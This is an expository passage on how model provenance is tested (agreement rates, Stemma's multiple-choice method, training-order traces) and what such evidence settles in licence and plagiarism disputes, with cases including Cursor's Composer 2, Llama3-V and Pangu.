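Independent models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same text. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found an example in Pythia, a family of research models with public training data. Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-1.4B-deduped were trained separately, the second on the same text with duplicates removed. The two models agreed on 79.8% of prompts, whereas Pythia-1.4B and a model actually fine-tuned from it agreed on only 77.1%. Ten unrelated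 controls, the base models from Nikolić and colleagues' first collection, agreed with Pythia-1.4B on 49–65% of prompts. The agreement test would therefore have wrongly identified one of the two independent models as derived from the other, with a p-value of about 0.00001. Kuditipudi and colleagues took their prompts from the Pythia training text, which may have produced more agreement than new sentences would have.

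The test also assumes that the controls give a fair baseline. If the suspect is a medical model and all the controls are general-purpose models, any other medical model may look like its parent. If one of the controls descends from the suspected parent, it may agree with the suspect almost as often as the parent does, which would hide a real derivation. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which contained more specialised models. In the Pythia case, the ideal control would be a third model trained independently on nearly the same text, but a licensor will rarely have one.

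### Stemma: comparing multiple-choice answers

Chat products cause a further problem because the software wraps each message in formatting that marks it as part of a conversation, and often adds hidden instructions. A chat model that receives "Scholars carefully examined the fragile" may therefore respond with a request for clarification instead of finishing the sentence.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) measured the effect of chat formatting using the agreement rate alone, without controls. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, was 0.988 when every model received plain text but only 0.556 when the chat models received their usual formatting. Guessing gives 0.5. Controls might have recovered some of the loss, since the formatting presumably lowers the suspect's agreement with every model, but the paper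 did not test this.

Their own method, Stemma, asks multiple-choice questions, so that differently worded replies still reduce to the same few options. For a model M and an option d, they define a decision region as

R_d = {q : M answers question q with d}

A fine-tuned model should keep much of its parent's division of questions into regions, including the parent's mistakes. Nobody can ask every possible question, so Stemma selects a small number of informative ones:

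1. Give the suspected parent 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public set of exam-style questions. Ask each one four times, rotating the options so that the parent's preference for a particular letter does not decide the answer.
2. Keep the questions on which the parent chooses the same wrong answer more than half the time and an unrelated model chooses it less than half the time.
3. From these, select the 40 that rank highest on a score. The score favours wrong answers that the parent strongly prefers to the alternatives and that the unrelated model seldom gives.
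4. Ask the suspect the 40 questions in all four arrangements, and calculate the share of the 160 answers that match the parent's.

Stemma uses wrong answers because capable models often agree on the right ones. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B and its version fine-tuned to follow requests chose the same option on 32 of 40 random questions, while Qwen2.5-7B and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 21. On 40 questions selected by Stemma, the related pair agreed on 39 and the unrelated pair on 10.

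To use Stemma, the tester needs the parent model's token probabilities to select the questions, but only text from the suspect model. A licensor can therefore compare its own model with a competitor's hosted product. Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs drawn from 56 public models, including merged, quantised and specialised versions. The AUC was 0.967, and Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs when the threshold was set to allow at most 1% false positives.

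A second experiment varied how a service might run the models. The team changed the randomness of the answers, added retrieved documents to the questions, and gave the models hidden instructions, including one to imitate Stephen Hawking. Across 1,260 pairs, the AUC was 0.995 and Stemma found 93.5% of related pairs at the same false-positive limit. These figures are higher than in the first experiment, probably because the suspects were only base models and their standard instruction-tuned versions, with no merges or specialised versions.

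The one per cent false-positive rate is uncertain because it represents fewer than seven of the 672 pairs, and the team set the threshold using the same pairs it used to measure accuracy. A tester who has to fix the threshold in advance may see a different rate. The experiment also counted all members of a model's family as related, so a high score could mean that one model is the other's parent, child or sibling. The MMLU questions are public, so a developer could train a model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions to reduce this risk, and advise against basing attribution or enforcement on a score alone.

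When all models received plain text, the simple agreement rate had a slightly higher AUC than Stemma (0.988 against 0.965), but Stemma found more related pairs at the 1% limit (89.8% against 81.6%).

### Looking for traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues devised a test that does not depend on how much unrelated models resemble each other. Developers usually shuffle their training examples at random, and a model tends to memorize later examples slightly better than earlier ones. Models fine-tuned from it inherit this pattern. The researchers compare this to a palimpsest, a manuscript on which traces of older writing remain under the new.

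The tester takes a sample of training examples and obtains the probability that the suspect assigns to each. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so the tester divides this probability by the one from an unrelated reference model. The test statistic is

ρ(log[p_S(xᵢ) / p_R(xᵢ)], tᵢ)

where p_S and p_R are the probabilities from the suspect and the reference model, xᵢ is a training example and tᵢ is its position in training. The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings follow each other. If the suspect's development had nothing to do with this training run, the order of the examples is random with respect to the suspect's memory, and any correlation is due to chance. Statisticians know how ρ varies by chance, so the tester can convert it directly into a p-value. A poorly chosen reference model makes the test less sensitive, but does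 not cause false positives as long as it is also independent of the training run.

The correlations are typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs 100,000 or more short passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied it to over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, which had between 1 billion and 12 billion weights. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The fine-tuning that made three of the models the hardest to detect also made them much worse than their parents at predicting ordinary text.

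The method also gave the right answer for the Pythia models that would mislead the agreement test. Pythia-1.4B showed a clear trace of its own training order (p ≈ 10⁻²³) but not of its deduplicated counterpart's (p = 0.15). The fine-tuned model with 77.1% agreement showed a trace of its real parent's order (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁹) but not of the other model's (p = 0.32). The researchers also found that the model published as Pythia-2.8B-deduped was apparently mislabelled, since it carried a strong trace of the order in which other Pythia models had seen the original text, duplicates included.

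A positive result is also evidence of which model came first. If the licensor had copied the accused company's model, as the company might claim, the licensor would have shuffled its data after that model already existed, so the company's model could not contain a trace of that order.

However, the test identifies the order of the training data, not a particular set of weights. Pythia models of several sizes trained on the same data in the same order, each starting from its own random weights. All show the trace, although none was built from another. A licensor that reuses one shuffle for several models faces the same ambiguity.

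### What the training-order test costs

The main obstacle is that the test requires the training order, which most developers of open-weight models keep private. A licensor can run the test on its own records, but outsiders cannot check the result without seeing those records. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose that developers disclose the order of only some of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

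The test works best when the suspect model's interface returns token probabilities. If it returns only text, the tester can submit the beginning of a training passage and check whether the next token matches the original. In a trial on OLMo-7B without fine-tuning, 3 million passages with one response each gave a p-value of 0.00016. Four responses each lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The researchers estimated that testing a hosted model could cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. Request limits may be a bigger problem than price, since Chen ran into them in a study with only 4,320 requests. A chat product may also reply to a passage instead of continuing it, a problem that did not arise in the OLMo-7B trial.

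Kuditipudi and colleagues also considered testers who cannot query the suspect model and have only text it may have written, such as a social media account's posts. One test checks whether phrases that the text shares with the training data come disproportionately from late in training. It needed at least several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most accounts publish. Another test repeats the last part of the original training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. In experiments with very small models, it worked with as few as 320 tokens, but it stopped working after the model was fine-tuned on an amount of data equal to about 1% of its original training set. Retraining copies of a large model would also be expensive.

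### What each method requires and establishes

None of these methods reliably distinguishes inherited weights from imitation. A model trained on another model's answers may pick up that model's word choices and mistakes. It could conceivably also pick up traces of the order of that model's training data, since Kuditipudi and colleagues found such traces in generated text. A positive result may therefore reflect distillation or training on synthetic data.

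| Method | What the tester needs to know about the parent | What the tester needs from the suspect | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement test (Nikolić and colleagues) | Its next tokens, and those of suitable controls | Next tokens for about 500 to 3,000 prompts, preferably without chat formatting | The suspect resembles the parent more than it resembles any control |
| Stemma (Zhang and colleagues) | Its token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, and an unrelated model's answers | 160 multiple-choice answers, plus some practice questions to find a suitable format | The two models share unusual mistakes and probably belong to the same family |
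| Training-order test (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The order of at least some of its training data | Token probabilities for 100,000 or more passages, or millions of text replies | The suspect's development depended on that training order, directly or through another model |

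## What can evidence of derivation settle in a licence dispute?

Nikolić and colleagues describe a dispute in which company A publishes a model under a restrictive licence and startup B releases a suspiciously similar one. To show that B broke the licence, A must establish that B's model descends from A's, that the licence covers models modified in the way B's was, and that B failed to meet one of the licence's conditions. A provenance test can provide evidence only of descent. For the rest, A needs the wording of the licence, any other agreement that might give B permission, and facts about B's business, such as its revenue or what its customers see on screen.

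B may therefore have done nothing wrong even if its model is found to be derived from another. Many open-weight licences allow anyone to modify a model and sell the result.

A finding that the two models share no weights does not always rule out a licence breach. Google's terms for the earlier Gemma models, for instance, also cover models trained to imitate Gemma's outputs. If a licence covers only the weights and modified versions of them, the same finding would probably settle the dispute.

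### Conditions that follow a derived model

The MIT licence, a very common software licence, lets anyone use, modify and sell the licensed work. Its one condition is that the copyright notice and the permission itself must accompany "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". That phrase was written long before anyone published model weights, and it is hard to apply to them. Fine-tuning may change nearly every weight by a tiny amount, leaving no portion of the parent intact even though the two sets of weights have a cosine similarity of 0.99. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the result contains a substantial portion of the original.

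The *Apache 2.0 License* avoids this problem by expressly covering "Derivative Works". Anyone who distributes one must give recipients a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed, and keep any of the original's copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices that still apply.

Under both licences, the duties arise when a company distributes copies of the model. A company that keeps its modified weights on its own servers and sells only the answers distributes no copies, so it can generally build on a parent model without telling anyone. A test based on those answers could therefore prove which parent the company used without revealing a breach.

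Meta attaches more conditions to its Llama models. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires every copy that a company distributes to include a text file with the notice "Llama 4 is licensed under the Llama 4 Community License", followed by Meta's copyright line. According to *Llama 授權協議分析*, an unofficial bilingual summary, a distributor must also prominently display "Built with Llama" and begin the name of any new AI model with "Llama". If the Norwegian company in the earlier example had built its medical model on Llama 4, it would have needed to call the model something like Llama Fjord instead of Fjord.

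Under the Llama 4 licence, a company needs Meta's individual permission if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before Llama 4 came out. This condition would not cover a company that grew past 700 million a year later. Meta set the same limit in its licence for Llama 3.2.

Moonshot AI's licence for its Kimi models keeps the standard MIT text and adds a requirement for products with many users or high revenue. The addition appears in the licences for the original Kimi K2, reproduced in full in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, and for Kimi K2 Thinking, published as Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025). A commenter in the discussion *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* quoted the updated version for the later Kimi K2.5. It requires a company to "prominently display 'Kimi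 K2.5' on the user interface" if it uses the model "or any derivative works thereof" in a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Unlike the notice conditions, this requirement applies to hosted services, because it depends on use rather than on distributing copies.

Moonshot changed its terms again for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the new licence no longer carries the MIT name. Under it, a "Model as a Service" business that, together with its affiliates, earns more than $20 million in any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. For such businesses, the revenue limit is about a twelfth of the old one.

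| Licence | Main conditions for a derived model | What a licensor must establish besides descent |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Include the copyright and permission notices | That the company passed on a copy or substantial portion, and that the notices were missing |
| Apache 2.0 | Pass on the licence, mark changed files, keep existing notices | That the company distributed the model, and which notices the parent carried |
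| Llama 4 | Include Meta's notice, display "Built with Llama", begin the name with "Llama"; very large companies need permission | How the company released the model, what it called it, and how many users it had at the relevant date |
| Kimi K2.5 | Display the name "Kimi K2.5" in products above a certain size | The product's users or revenue, what its interface shows, and whether another agreement applies |
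| Kimi K3 | Sign a separate agreement, for large model-hosting businesses | The kind of business, its group's revenue, and whether it signed an agreement |

Licence terms change between releases, so a licensor has to know which version the other company started from. Some tests only indicate that two models belong to the same family. Such a result could link a product to Kimi without showing whether its maker should have displayed "Kimi K2" or "Kimi K2.5", or signed an agreement. Release dates sometimes settle this. A product from March 2026 is unlikely to descend from weights that Moonshot published in July.

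### Cursor's Composer 2

The coding company Cursor released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Its launch post called Composer 2 "frontier-level" for coding and listed prices and benchmark scores, but did not identify the model it was built from, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The post did mention "continued pretraining", which implies that Cursor started from an existing model.

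Less than a day later, a developer who posts as Fynn found out which one by routing the traffic between the Cursor program and the company's servers through a local proxy that recorded it. According to VentureBeat, the traffic contained the model identifier "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Anysphere is the company behind Cursor, "k2p5" evidently stands for K2.5, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon did so again.

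Nobody had compared any weights, which were on private servers. Cursor or one of its suppliers had assigned the identifier, which could have been wrong or out of date, but a company is unlikely to name its own product after someone else's by mistake. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026) reports that Moonshot's engineers then analysed the model publicly. Outsiders without access to the weights can also compare tokenizers, though a match would have been weaker evidence than the identifier.

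Moonshot at first raised concerns about a possible licence violation. Tech Newsday reported that Cursor's revenue was above the $20 million monthly limit, and that its interface showed the model as Composer 2, with no mention of Kimi.

Cursor admitted the connection within hours. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at the company, said that about a quarter of the computation behind the final model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. On those figures, Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported the quarter as a share of "pretraining", while VentureBeat and eWeek reported it as a share of all computation. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that the company should have named Kimi in its launch post.

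The share of computation does not affect whether Composer 2 is a derived model. Cisco's Constitution makes no exception for heavy retraining, and neither does Moonshot's display clause, which covers any derivative work. The share of computation also doesn't measure how far the weights moved, because a long training run can change them only slightly.

On 20 March, Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said Cursor's access to Kimi K2.5 was "part of an authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot added that Cursor was using the model through Fireworks AI, which hosts models and provides the systems for training and running them (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

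Cursor later gave a fuller account in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The company compared possible base models on knowledge of code, ability to predict Cursor's own code, and ability to keep track of a program's state, and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion at a time. Cursor's reinforcement learning updated all the weights. Cursor also added some new layers to speed up the output and trained these from scratch, so a small part of the system does not descend from Kimi.

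No provenance test could have revealed the arrangement with Fireworks, and an outsider could not have known about it. Without that information, the case against Cursor would have looked complete by 20 March. The company had admitted that its model was derived from another, the clause covered derivative works, the reported revenue was above the limit, and the original model's name was missing from the interface.

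Moonshot did not mention the display clause in its statement. The commercial agreement may have replaced the public licence, in which case Cursor had to meet only the agreement's terms. Or it may have given Cursor access to the model while leaving the display requirement in force. VentureBeat, writing after Moonshot's statement, described the use as commercially licensed but suggested that Cursor might not originally have met the attribution requirements. Neither proof of derivation nor permission to use the model showed whether Cursor had met every condition of the licence.

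Much of the criticism was about candour rather than licensing. People objected to a company presenting someone else's base model as its own work, much as researchers object to plagiarism. Sanger promised to name the base next time. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) identified Kimi K2.5 as the base on the same day. Faisal (2026) reported in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that by November Cursor had told two congressional committees it might phase out Chinese models.

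### How licence terms disappear

Cursor's omission attracted attention because the product was famous. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often licence terms disappear between models and the applications that use them. They collected records of 1.6 million models and about 365,000 datasets on Hugging Face in April 2025, and selected 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for files that mentioned those models. To exclude programs that mentioned a model only in a comment, they analysed the code's structure and looked for about 11,000 known ways of loading or running a model. This left 136,375 repositories that used 6,999 models.

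The team used a scanning program to identify the licences in each repository, then compared them with the models' licences using compatibility rules. The rules flagged 35.5% of the links between models and repositories (128,568 of 362,424). In 85% of the flagged links, the model had a licence written for machine learning, often with restrictions on use, while the application had a permissive licence such as MIT. In another 7%, the developer had restricted the model to non-commercial use. Among applications that used a model with a machine-learning licence, only 0.4% had such a licence themselves.

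The result depends heavily on the rules, which Jewitt and colleagues wrote partly by interpreting the machine-learning licences themselves. With rules from an earlier study, the share of conflicts was 1.1%, and with the European Union's rules it was 3.2%. The team argues that the older rules miss conflicts because they cover conventional software licences but not the newer restrictions on how people may use a model. That probably explains much of the gap.

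But the new rules may also overcount breaches. On the team's own reading, a developer whose application uses a model with a machine-learning licence must include the model's terms but can license the application's own code differently, so a permissive licence on the code is not in itself a breach. Many programs also contain only a model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when run. The programmer has not distributed the model, so conditions on distribution may not apply. The 35.5% is best read as the share of links in which the licence labels appear to conflict, some of which would turn out to be breaches.

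Provenance tests would not have helped with these conflicts. Every application in the study named its model in the code, so the programmers knew where their models came from and anyone reading the code could find out.

Licence paperwork is often missing because the model's own publisher never included it. A follow-up study, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). Only 171 (4.2%) included the full licence text, and only 132 included both the text and a copyright notice. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, seven had both. Among the applications built on such models, 74% had both.

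Even when a publisher had documented its model properly, applications seldom kept the model's copyright notice. The team traced 2,104 links from such models to applications, and the application had kept the notice in 121 of them. The search could have missed files with unusual names, but it recovered about 94% of the licence text found by full scans, so missed files explain little of the result.

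The team found 907 applications that use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model labelled Apache 2.0 whose repository lacks the full licence text. The applications' developers could find the standard text elsewhere, but they can't preserve a copyright notice that the publisher never wrote. A licensor who accuses another company of removing a notice should therefore first check that the original model came with one.

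In the follow-up study's data, about 30% of models on Hugging Face declared a base model. Some of the rest have no parent, while others have one that their publisher didn't mention. A provenance test could add information about models in that last group.

### Whether the law protects weights

A licensor also needs a legal basis for enforcing its conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, and contract and unfair-competition law each have limits.

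Open-source licences are usually based on copyright. The owner of a copyrighted work controls who may copy, modify or distribute it, and the licence permits everyone else to do so on certain conditions. A user who ignores those conditions may lose that permission and infringe the copyright. Jewitt and colleagues (2026), who are software researchers and not lawyers, cite two rulings that support this reasoning. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a US appeals court treated the conditions of an open-source licence as enforceable under copyright law. In *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange*, a French appeal court awarded substantial damages in 2024 for violations of the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms.

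Both cases concerned software that people had written. Their reasoning applies to weights only if copyright protects weights too. If it does not, a company needs no copyright permission to use the weights, so ignoring the licence would not infringe copyright.

The argument against copyright protection for a model's weights is that an optimisation program calculated them and no person chose the individual values. US copyright law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court held in 1991 that hard work alone does not earn protection, so the cost of training doesn't help the developer's claim. The argument for protection is that people chose the training data, the design and the order of training, and kept adjusting these until they liked the result. A photographer also lets a machine form the image and still owns the copyright. But a photographer can usually predict and control what the picture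 will show, whereas a developer doesn't plan the value of any individual weight.

A model's repository usually contains other files besides the weights. These may include code and documentation that people wrote, which copyright ordinarily protects. A company that copied these files along with the weights could have infringed copyright even if anyone were free to copy the weights. Comparing the files would be enough to show that they were copied, without testing the weights.

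Rulings on training data do not establish that a developer owns the weights it produces. Jewitt and colleagues describe *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which a US court rejected the argument that an AI company's use of copyrighted material was fair use, and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which a court granted Meta partial judgment on fair use. Both cases are about what a developer may take from authors. The theory that training compresses the training texts into the weights does not establish the developer's ownership either. If a court accepted that a model contains copies of the texts, the rights in those copies would belong to the texts' authors, not the model's developer.

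A contract claim doesn't require copyright. If B accepted A's terms to download the model, A can argue that B broke a promise. But a contract normally binds only the parties to it, so someone who gets the weights from a third party's unlabelled copy may never have agreed to anything, even if a test proves that the weights came from A. In the United States, federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that is in substance a copyright claim. A may also struggle to show what it lost when B left a notice off a free model. The legal scholars Henderson and Lemley, whom Jewitt and colleagues cite, consider many restrictions in AI companies' terms of use legally fragile, compared with conditions in the licence text itself.

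Trade-secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, so it suits a company whose closed model was stolen but is of little use to a developer who has published the weights. Unfair-competition law differs more from country to country. A licensor might argue that a rival misled customers about who built the rival's model, or that the rival took unfair advantage of the licensor's investment. Either argument could succeed even if copyright doesn't protect the weights, but the licensor would probably have to prove deception or commercial harm as well as copying.

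The value of a provenance test depends on which of these claims the licensor brings. Copyright law allows people to create the same thing independently, so the question in a copyright claim over weights would be whether B copied them, which is very close to what a weight test examines. If the licensor claims that B misled its customers, the test could show that a statement such as "trained from scratch" was false. In a contract claim over training on A's outputs, a weight test could be negative even though B had broken its promise.

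### What each side can do with a result

A licensor with a positive test result should check its own agreements before it accuses anyone. Moonshot first raised licence concerns about Composer 2 but later said the use was authorised. A large developer may reach customers through several hosting companies, and the engineers who recognise their model in a rival's product may not know which agreements the sales department has signed.

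If the licensor finds no agreement, it can save dated copies of the product's interface, model card and any notices, since the other company can change them within minutes. The licensor can then ask for a correction. Displaying a name or adding a text file takes little effort, and a company that has made an honest mistake will often prefer that to arguing about its model's ancestry. In the 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86% of the conflicts it found between models and applications.

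Other breaches are harder to repair. If a company has built a commercial product on a model licensed only for non-commercial use, adding a notice will not fix the breach. The company has to negotiate a new licence or rebuild the product on a different parent model. It therefore has much more reason to dispute the test, and the licensor may need a court to order disclosure of weights and training records.

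A downstream company that trained its own model can answer an accusation with its earliest checkpoints and training logs, and can let a neutral examiner compare the weights in confidence. A company that did use the licensor's model gains little from contesting a strong result, and should produce the agreement or notices that made its use lawful. This is easier if it recorded the parent model's exact version and saved the licence on the day it downloaded the model. A business buying a coding tool can also ask the vendor which model it was built on and under what terms, and can ask for a contract term that compensates it if the answer is wrong.

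Repositories such as Hugging Face can act without going to court. Jewitt and colleagues note that Hugging Face's policy calls for a licence file but that the site does not enforce this. The site could compare new uploads with a catalogue of known models and, when it finds a match, ask the uploader to name the parent and add the missing terms. It can also remove models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, and its staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's licence as the reason. The parent's licence thus served as grounds for removing a derived model, although it is unclear who asked for the removal.

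Automatic removal after a positive test would be a mistake, because a repository can't see private agreements. If Cursor had uploaded Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi K2.5, a scan would have found that the model descended from it, and the site might have deleted a model that Moonshot had authorised. Asking the uploader for an explanation first would avoid this. A repository also has no power over models that companies never upload, such as Composer 2.

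## How do researchers use evidence of derivation?

Researchers expect credit when others build on their work, whether or not a licence requires it, and evidence of derivation can reveal that credit is missing. They may also need this evidence to work out how many of the models in a study are independent, or which models may have inherited a flaw.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

On 29 May 2024, Siddharth Sharma, Aksh Garg and Mustafa Aljadery announced Llama3-V, a model that could answer questions about images. Sharma and Garg were Stanford undergraduates, and Aljadery studied at the University of Southern California. The three claimed that the model cost under $500 to train and performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4V, according to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*.

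Within days, a developer using the name pzc163 accused them of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model by Tsinghua University and the Chinese startup ModelBest. The developer posted the evidence on MiniCPM's Hugging Face page. The two models had the same structure and configuration file apart from some renamed variables. They also had the same tokenizer, including special tokens that the MiniCPM team had invented.

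Both projects said they had built their models on Meta's Llama 3, so a match between the language parts of their weights would have been little evidence that one model was built from the other. Useful evidence had to come from what the MiniCPM team had added.

Aljadery replied that his work predated MiniCPM's release and that he had taken only the tokenizer, from an earlier MiniCPM model. But that model's tokenizer was a different file. The model also came out before Llama 3, and Llama3-V used Llama 3's tokenizer with extra tokens.

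The MiniCPM team then tested both models on a skill that outsiders could not have known about, reading the Tsinghua bamboo slips, which are Chinese texts from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). The team had trained MiniCPM to do this using images that it had scanned and labelled itself and never published. On 1,000 of these images, Llama3-V gave exactly the same reading as MiniCPM 87% of the time. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, including 182 that both misread. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have misread only about 46 of the same images.

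These figures imply that both models read 752 images correctly. They agreed on about 870, so they must also have given the same wrong reading on roughly 118. Some characters are hard for any model, which would explain some shared errors but probably not so many identical ones. The team also compared other models based on Llama 3 and found no matching answers between any of them, but this is a weak control because those models had presumably never learned the script.

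Llama3-V's weights also ran in MiniCPM's code after someone renamed the parameters, though copying the code alone could explain that. Stronger evidence was that MiniCPM, after the team added random noise to its weights, scored almost the same as Llama3-V on the bamboo slips. The unpublished training data was also evidence of which model came first.

ModelBest had a stake in the result, but others could check part of it. Thousands of people had already downloaded Llama3-V, and the MiniCPM team uploaded a copy of the weights because the model's page had disappeared from Hugging Face.

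Sharma and Garg first conceded that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project for AI*. On 3 June they apologised and withdrew the model. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code of China's Model* reports that Sharma said Aljadery had written the code and had not answered their requests for the training code and proof of originality. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) quotes a statement in which Garg accepted responsibility for failing to check the work.

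MiniCPM had an Apache 2.0 licence, so Plagiarism Today concluded that the students could have used it legally with proper attribution. They would still have had to drop their claim to have built a rival to GPT-4V for $500.

### Pangu and Qwen

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Their evidence was mainly one statistic. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that parts of its layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen2.5-14B has no experts. They argued that Huawei had "upcycled" it, which means turning it into a mixture of experts and training it further. The paper lists six names but gives only "Honest AGI Community" as their affiliation.

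The attention part of each layer has four large tables of weights, called query, key, value and output. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each table, which measures how widely its weights spread around their average. For a model with L layers, this gives four curves of the form

S = (σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L)

where σ₁ is the standard deviation in the first layer, and so on. They rescaled each curve to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then correlated it with the other model's curve. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, which average 0.927.

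The team also examined models with known parents. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct had almost the same curves as the Llama model that NVIDIA had fine-tuned to make it. The most relevant case was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba made by upcycling a smaller Qwen model. Its curves were also similar to its parent's, so the pattern can persist after the kind of change that the team accused Huawei of making.

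It is less clear how often the pattern appears without derivation. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that some commentators on Chinese developer forums argued that standard deviations are not enough to judge similarity. Their objection is reasonable, because each standard deviation reduces millions of weights to one number, and two tables can have the same spread without having any weights in common.

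Correlation also exaggerates the similarity of smooth curves. The sequences (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 3, 4, 6) have a correlation of 0.99 because both rise steadily. If neighbouring layers tend to have similar spreads, a model with 48 layers provides far fewer than 48 independent points of comparison.

Most pairs among the 12 models that Yoon and colleagues compared were well below 0.927, but some within the Qwen family reached 0.9. They described the family's range of 0.4 to 0.9 as natural variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods. This is also a problem for the evidence, because if similar training can produce 0.9 without copying, 0.927 is much less remarkable than it looks beside the typical pair. The team found a similar match in the feed-forward weights, the other main part of each layer, but showed only one other pair for comparison.

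The accusers also found the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's code. This is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but it could have done so and still trained its own weights. The two models use different tokenizers. Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had assigned new random embeddings to the tokens that did not match, but they had no direct evidence of this.

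On 5 July 2025, a day after the paper appeared, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that the model was "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab said that it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips and had properly licensed and marked all open-source components (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). Alibaba had not commented by 7 July. The analysis was deleted from GitHub, but an archived copy survived.

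The question remains open. Bin Adil and Aamir use the same statistic as one of four signals in their testing tool, but reported no new test of Pangu in July 2026. Huawei and Alibaba both published their models' weights, so a neutral examiner could try a more specific test, such as one that matches individual hidden units.

The evidence against Llama3-V was much stronger than the evidence against Pangu because it came from several sources that could have contradicted each other, and the shared knowledge of unpublished data had almost no innocent explanation. Two of the three developers then apologised. In the Pangu case, all the numerical evidence came from one way of summarising weights, the accusers chose the comparison models, and the accused company denied the claim. The 0.927 figure was a good reason to investigate further, but it did not justify the paper's accusations of misconduct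 and fabrication.

### Mapping model families

People investigated both cases because someone happened to notice a resemblance. Other researchers have tried to map the ancestry of public models in advance, using publishers' statements or the weights.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the listings of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A listing can include a tag that names the model's parent, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over several generations. Of these, 18 were direct children, five fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Some other families extended to nearly 40 generations.

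The researchers then compared the models' listings, which record features such as licence, language and task. They counted how often each listing used particular terms, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated the cosine similarity between listings. Models in the same family had more similar listings than random pairs did. More surprisingly, the listings of two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more similar to each other than either was to the parent's.

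Laufer and colleagues take this as a sign that developers tend to change models in the same direction. Fine-tuning software may explain part of the similarity, because it often writes the model's description too. About 30% of derived models had descriptions containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The study compared what publishers wrote about their models, so it does not show that siblings are also closer in their weights or behaviour.

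The map did show how licences and descriptions change from parent to child models. In about 15% of 320,065 parent–child links, the child had a different licence from its parent, often a more permissive one. For example, when a child of a model under Google's Gemma terms had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. Children's descriptions were also about half as long as their parents' on average. A user who reads only the latest model's page may therefore miss the original terms and much of the original documentation.

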